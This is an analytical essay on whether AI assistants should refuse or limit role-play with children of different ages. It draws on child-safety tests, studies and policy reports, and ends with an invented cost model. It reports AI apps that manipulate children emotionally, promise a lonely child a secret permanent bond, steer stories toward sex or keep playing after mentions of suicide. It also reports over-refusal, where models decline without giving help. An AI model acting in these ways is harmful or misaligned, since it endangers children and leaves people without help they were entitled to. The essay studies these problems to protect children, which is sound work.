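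This answer is good, but it narrows the premise. The worrying accounts are about personas that someone returned to for weeks or months. There seems to be no report of a child who played shop for ten minutes and then couldn't give up the shopkeeper character. The premise is plausible for lasting personas at any age, and for a toy that tells a four-year-old it loves her when nobody has suggested a game. It has almost no support for short games that the child starts.

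### Whether the bonds are harmful

The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry (AACAP) represents more than 11,000 psychiatrists. Its July 2026 fact sheet for parents, *AI Chatbots*, warns that AI companions "are not safe for children" and advises parents to strongly consider restricting or removing access. AACAP gives several reasons. Attachment to a companion can isolate a young person and may worsen depression or anxiety. Children need to practise disagreement and tension with their peers, and a companion that agrees with everything doesn't give them that practice. Companions may also agree with dangerous ideas or bring up sex, and companies' safeguards are not foolproof.

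The academy's advice is narrower than blanket refusal. It concerns AI companions, which the academy describes as programs that respond like a helpful friend. The academy advises parents to discourage teenagers from using companions until they are mature enough, without naming an age, and recommends that families use AI tools together. A mother and son who ask an assistant to play a dragon are not clearly going against this advice. The fact sheet is a short guide, not a review of research, so its authority comes mainly from clinical experience.

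*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant long-term study so far, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to do so later as well, and heavier use later was associated with lower well-being. Differences in face-to-face time with other people accounted for most of that link, as heavier users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others in person felt worse.

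The effect was very small. For someone who initially used the chatbots more intensively than about five-sixths of the other users, continued use was associated with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations below an average user's a year later, a difference too small to notice in daily life. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the same survey measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being. Chatbots may crowd out friends, or people with few friends may turn to chatbots. The study was not designed to measure effects on children.

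Guingrich and Graziano's trial compared a companion chatbot with word games. At a follow-up four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to a review of the research, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). This finding counts against the claim that AI companions are inherently addictive.

Averages can hide a few severe cases, though, and trials of adults can't rule out harm to a lonely 12-year-old. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) responds to this uncertainty by putting the burden of proof on companies. It argues that proposed bans on AI companions for children are really recalls, like those governments already use for cars and medicines until their makers fix them. A company could sell its product again once it had shown that the product was safe.

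The best argument for keeping AI friends away from children is that companies should have to supply proof first, since they profit from these products and are best placed to pay for trials. This requirement also improves on blanket refusal, because a company knows what it must do to end the restriction. But Brookings applies it to bots that companies design to simulate human companionship. Demanding the same proof before an assistant may pretend to sell a child apples would be hard to justify.

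### Whether narrower limits fail

A company could allow some character play and forbid the dangerous kinds. Tests of current products suggest that many companies do this badly. In *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, the child-safety testing project KORA had software pose as children and teenagers in 1,144 conversations with 11 apps. A second program graded the replies and failed 47% of the conversations. One app told software posing as a lonely 10-year-old, "No judging, no leaving, ever," and promised to keep her secret. The apps' settings and policies looked safer than their replies.

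AI toys also did poorly when Common Sense Media tested them. According to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026), testers judged 27% of the toys' responses unsuitable for children, and unsafe role play was among the problems. Common Sense Media concluded that the toys "aren't safe for kids 5 and under".

These results show that existing limits are weak, but good ones may still be possible, since there is evidence that models can do much better. Herlin, in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, reports an earlier KORA test in which every model improved when told it was talking to a child, by 26 points out of 100 on average. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested 13 models on questions typical of 7- to 11-year-olds. On a scale from 1 to 5, no model averaged above 3.31 when nothing suggested that a child was asking,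 but every model averaged above 3.8 when it was told the child's age. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that one of the six companion apps in the Harvard study of farewells used no emotional pressure.

Defenders of refusal can point out that the improvement was smaller than average in the areas that matter most for character play. Scores for psychological and emotional safety rose by only 14 points in Herlin's test, and the models averaged just 27% on attachment to the AI. In simulations by Arif and colleagues, quality also tended to fall as a conversation went on, even when the model knew the child's age. But this decline came mainly from generic refusals and a loss of emotional support, not from more harmful content, so a rule that produced more refusals could make it worse.

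Refusal also has the same main weakness as narrower limits, because the company has to know who is a child. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that some young people apparently still get into Character.AI by giving a false age. KORA found that Character.AI promised a simulated 10-year-old a secret and permanent bond, seemingly months after the company closed open-ended chat to minors.

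Herlin's test also casts doubt on whether safety rules should target characters. How often a model suggested turning to a parent or another trusted adult accounted for 77% of the differences in safety between models, while how well it avoided acting like a human or a companion accounted for only 1%. The 77% figure may be inflated, because a grader who thinks children should talk to adults will give high marks to a model that recommends it. The 1% figure still suggests that a model can stop acting like a person without becoming much safer.

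The main advantage of blanket refusal is that it is easier to check. Anyone can see whether an assistant agreed to be a dragon, but judging whether it let the child lead the story takes time, and people may disagree. Even so, a company would have to decide whether the rule covers playing a waiter in a French lesson or reading the villain's lines from a school play.

### Whether little is lost

Young children often pretend without software, so a four-year-old whose tablet refuses to play a dragon can still play one herself. No study has shown that an AI persona improves young children's imagination.

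Ambrose opposes bans on broader grounds in the August 2026 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. ITIF argues that banning chatbots for all minors would cut them off from support available at any hour, force adults to prove their age and probably conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. It also expects children to get round a ban. ITIF would rather let parents set limits, with a signal on the child's device that tells apps the user is underage. It concedes that some children may confuse fictional experiences with real ones, and it wants Congress to fund more research.

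Most of the benefits ITIF wants to protect would remain if assistants refused character play. An assistant can explain fractions, listen to a worried teenager and give out a crisis number in its own voice. ITIF argues against taking chatbots away, which would be a much greater loss than taking away only their characters.

Some of what young people would lose under a blanket refusal does depend on characters. Several of the young people in Namvarpour and colleagues' study said they used companion apps for comfort and creativity. One had relied on an app to manage their mental health and could no longer use it because of their age. These users objected to losing everything at once, but they accepted some limits, and one recommended blocking sexual material for younger users. Teenagers who find it easier to describe panic through a scene would also lose that option. A four-year-old would lose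 much less, because they have plenty of other pretend play. The youngest children also understand AI least, and both differences favour stricter rules for them than for teenagers.

Clumsy refusals can themselves do harm. In Arif and colleagues' test, 83.8% of the replies about self-harm involved a refusal without adequate guidance when nothing suggested that a child was asking. These refusals were not about character play, but they show how easily a model can decline a request without helping the person who made it. Tests may miss this kind of failure. *CAREBench* (2026), another set of child-safety tests, acknowledges that it contains only prompts that a model should decline or redirect, so a model that also refused every harmless game would lose no marks.

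### Six requests at three ages

Together, the four premises make a good case against a persona that befriends a child for months, but a poor case against a short game. The table applies both arguments to six requests, and its answers for each age are judgements rather than findings.

| Request | How like a child's own pretend play? | Which premises for refusal hold? | Age 4 | Age 9 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
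| Voices in a bedtime story | Much like listening to a parent read | The fourth, if a parent can read instead | Yes, with an adult | Yes | Yes |
| A shopkeeper game | Very | The fourth, when there is someone to play with | Yes, with an adult | Yes | Yes |
| A historical figure for homework | Not very, since the aim is to learn | None clearly | Rarely arises | Yes, with the facts marked | Yes |
| A dragon for twenty minutes | Very, if the child leads | The fourth, mainly for the youngest | Yes, with an adult | Yes | Yes |
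| A friend who remembers every day | It lasts as long, but a company controls it | The first, perhaps the second, and the third so far | No | No | Only for a continuing story |
| A romantic partner | Hardly at all | The first three, and mostly the fourth | No | No | No |

Playing a historical figure carries a different risk from playing the other characters. A nine-year-old who interviews a Roman soldier is unlikely to become emotionally attached to him, but she may copy an invented fact into her homework. The assistant can address this by dropping the character at the end and listing what it made up. Neugnot-Cerioli reports that the experts she consulted had more confidence in systems with a clear purpose, such as this one, than in systems that gradually begin to replace a relationship.

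The time limit matters for the dragon because a dragon that comes back every evening and asks about school has become the friend who remembers. To notice this, the software has to record how often the child plays, which slightly reduces the child's privacy. A count of sessions would be enough, without any record of what the child said.

A 15-year-old writing a long fantasy with an AI needs the software to remember plot details, such as the wizard's death in chapter three. It doesn't need to remember personal details, such as the fact that her parents are getting divorced.

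An AI romantic partner for a 15-year-old is the most disputed case. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 American parents and people with a background in developmental psychology about young people's real conversations on Character.AI. Twelve thought romantic role play could be acceptable for teenagers under some conditions, and compared it to fan fiction and teen romance novels. Six thought it was wrong for anyone under 18. The interviewees were in strong agreement that sexually explicit role play was wrong for all minors.

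The twelve have a point about practice, but a teenager can get it without an AI boyfriend. She can rehearse asking someone out in a five-minute scene, or write a love story in which the AI plays neither lover. Users often report that chatbots pushed a story towards sex, so refusing to play a lasting romantic partner seems better until companies can show that they have stopped this.

### How limited permission would work

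The interviews also suggest how an AI should play a character. The people Yu and colleagues spoke to worried most when the AI took over. In one conversation, a young person only wanted to draw, and the character suddenly took them in its arms. So the first condition is that the child leads the story. A dragon can suggest a cave to explore, but it shouldn't bring in romance, secrets or a new kind of relationship that the child hasn't asked for.

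Character-play sessions should also have an end. Some interviewees proposed a timer that returns the user to a neutral "lobby" character, which would ask how the conversation had gone and whether they wanted to talk to someone else. This would give a teenager a moment to think, but a lobby character that always asks how the user is could become another AI friend. For a small child, an ending within the story would be enough, such as a dragon character flying home.

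The character should not claim to love or need the child. One interviewee praised an assistant that showed some warmth but kept its distance. Namvarpour and colleagues similarly recommend that an AI never express jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves. A dragon can still love its gold, but it shouldn't tell the child that it will be lonely without her.

When a child is distressed, the AI should drop the character. Yu and colleagues' interviewees noticed that characters designed for entertainment often kept the same tone when a conversation turned painful, and some kept chatting after a mention of suicidal thoughts. For milder problems, the interviewees preferred a "soft stop" inside the story to a flat refusal, which they thought might frustrate teenagers or make them more curious. One suggested that a Percy Jackson character in a romantic scene could button his shirt and leave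 the bedroom. That works for a romantic scene, but a child who is talking about hurting herself needs to know that the role-play has stopped.

The interviewees disagreed about the last condition, that an adult can see what is happening. Many of the parents wanted alerts about sex, drugs or bullying as well as emergencies. The experts mostly wanted to involve parents only in a crisis, since teenagers who expect to be watched may stop confiding in anyone. A reasonable compromise is to vary oversight by age. A four-year-old should have an adult in the room, a nine-year-old's parents could get a short summary, and a 15-year-old could have privacy except when there is a serious risk of harm.

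These conditions are untested. Yu and colleagues collected adults' opinions about teenagers but interviewed no teenagers, so applying the conditions to younger children is guesswork. Companies could adopt the conditions voluntarily, or a law could require them. ITIF would object to such a law because it opposes compulsory time limits and content rules and wants parents to choose.

### One message under three rules

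Suppose a nine-year-old has been playing with an AI dragon for ten minutes when she writes, "Can I live in your cave? Nobody at school likes me."

An AI playing the dragon with no limits might reply, "Stay for ever! I'm the only friend you need." The reply is warm and fits the story, and the girl may well be delighted. But it also encourages her to replace her classmates with a product, and no adult learns that she is unhappy.

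Under limited permission, the AI would stop playing the dragon and say, "Let's pause the game. I'm an AI, and what you said about school sounds hard. Who could you tell about it today?" This is probably the best of the three replies, but it depends on the software detecting that her second sentence is about her own life. The software would ruin a good scene if she was just playing an outcast princess, and it may completely miss what she meant if she was using the princess to talk about herself.

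The AI could also send the girl to the adult who is harming her. In Arif and colleagues' test, 65 replies were to questions in which a parent or relative might have been causing harm, and about a quarter of those replies sent the child to a parent or relative without any caution. The girl may also learn that telling the truth ends the game, and keep quiet next time.

Under blanket refusal, the assistant answers her first request with "I can't play characters, but I can help you write a dragon story." She has no dragon to get attached to, and if she mentions school while writing, the assistant can answer as kindly as it would under limited permission. But she may not mention it, because the dragon made it easy to say. She may also switch to an app that allows character play.

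### What the choice depends on

An expected cost is the cost of an outcome multiplied by how likely it is. Comparing expected costs shows which facts matter most to the choice between refusal and limited permission. All of the numbers here are invented:

- In one year, 10,000 children want an AI to play a character with them.
- A child who can't do this loses something worth 1 unit.
- Serious harm to a child, such as a dependence that needs treatment, costs 1,000 units.
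- Limited permission seriously harms 5 of the 10,000 children.
- Under refusal, 1,000 children switch to an app with no limits, which seriously harms 1 in 200 of them. The other 9,000 go without.

Refusal then causes a total loss of 14,000 units, with 9,000 from lost play and 5,000 from harm to five children on the other app. Limited permission causes a loss of 5,000 units from the five children it harms. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

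| Assumption | Cost of refusal | Cost of limited permission | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 14,000 | 5,000 | Limited permission |
| No children switch apps | 10,000 | 5,000 | Limited permission |
| Half the children switch apps | 30,000 | 5,000 | Limited permission |
| The lost play is worth nothing | 5,000 | 5,000 | Neither |
| Limited permission harms 20 children, not 5 | 14,000 | 20,000 | Refusal |

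Whether blanket refusal is justified depends on how many children limited permission would seriously harm. Under the original assumptions, blanket refusal and limited permission are equally good overall if that number is 14 in 10,000. Changing the assumptions about how many children switch, or how valuable the play is, moves the break-even point to between 5 and 30 in 10,000. Nobody has measured the true number, which could be below 1 or above 100 in 10,000.

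If no amount of play can make up for serious harm to a child, the choice depends on which rule harms fewer children. Giving harm more weight therefore doesn't settle the question in favour of refusal. It lowers the break-even point towards 5, the number of children who come to harm because refusal drove them to a worse app.

The number is also likely to differ between requests. Suppose limited permission harmed 1 child in 10,000 who asked for a short dragon game and 50 in 10,000 who asked for a daily friend, with 10,000 children making each request and the other assumptions unchanged. The total loss would be 28,000 units if the software refused both, 51,000 if it allowed both, and 15,000 if it allowed the dragon game and refused the friend. If the software can tell the two requests apart, a rule that can treat them differently will always do at least as well as one that treats them alike.

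Researchers could start to estimate the rate of serious harm by following children who use a limited service with their parents' consent, beginning with short games. If about 2,100 children took part and none came to serious harm, the researchers could be 95% confident that the rate was below 14 in 10,000. Some children would run into serious trouble even without the service, so a proper study would need a comparison group and many more participants.
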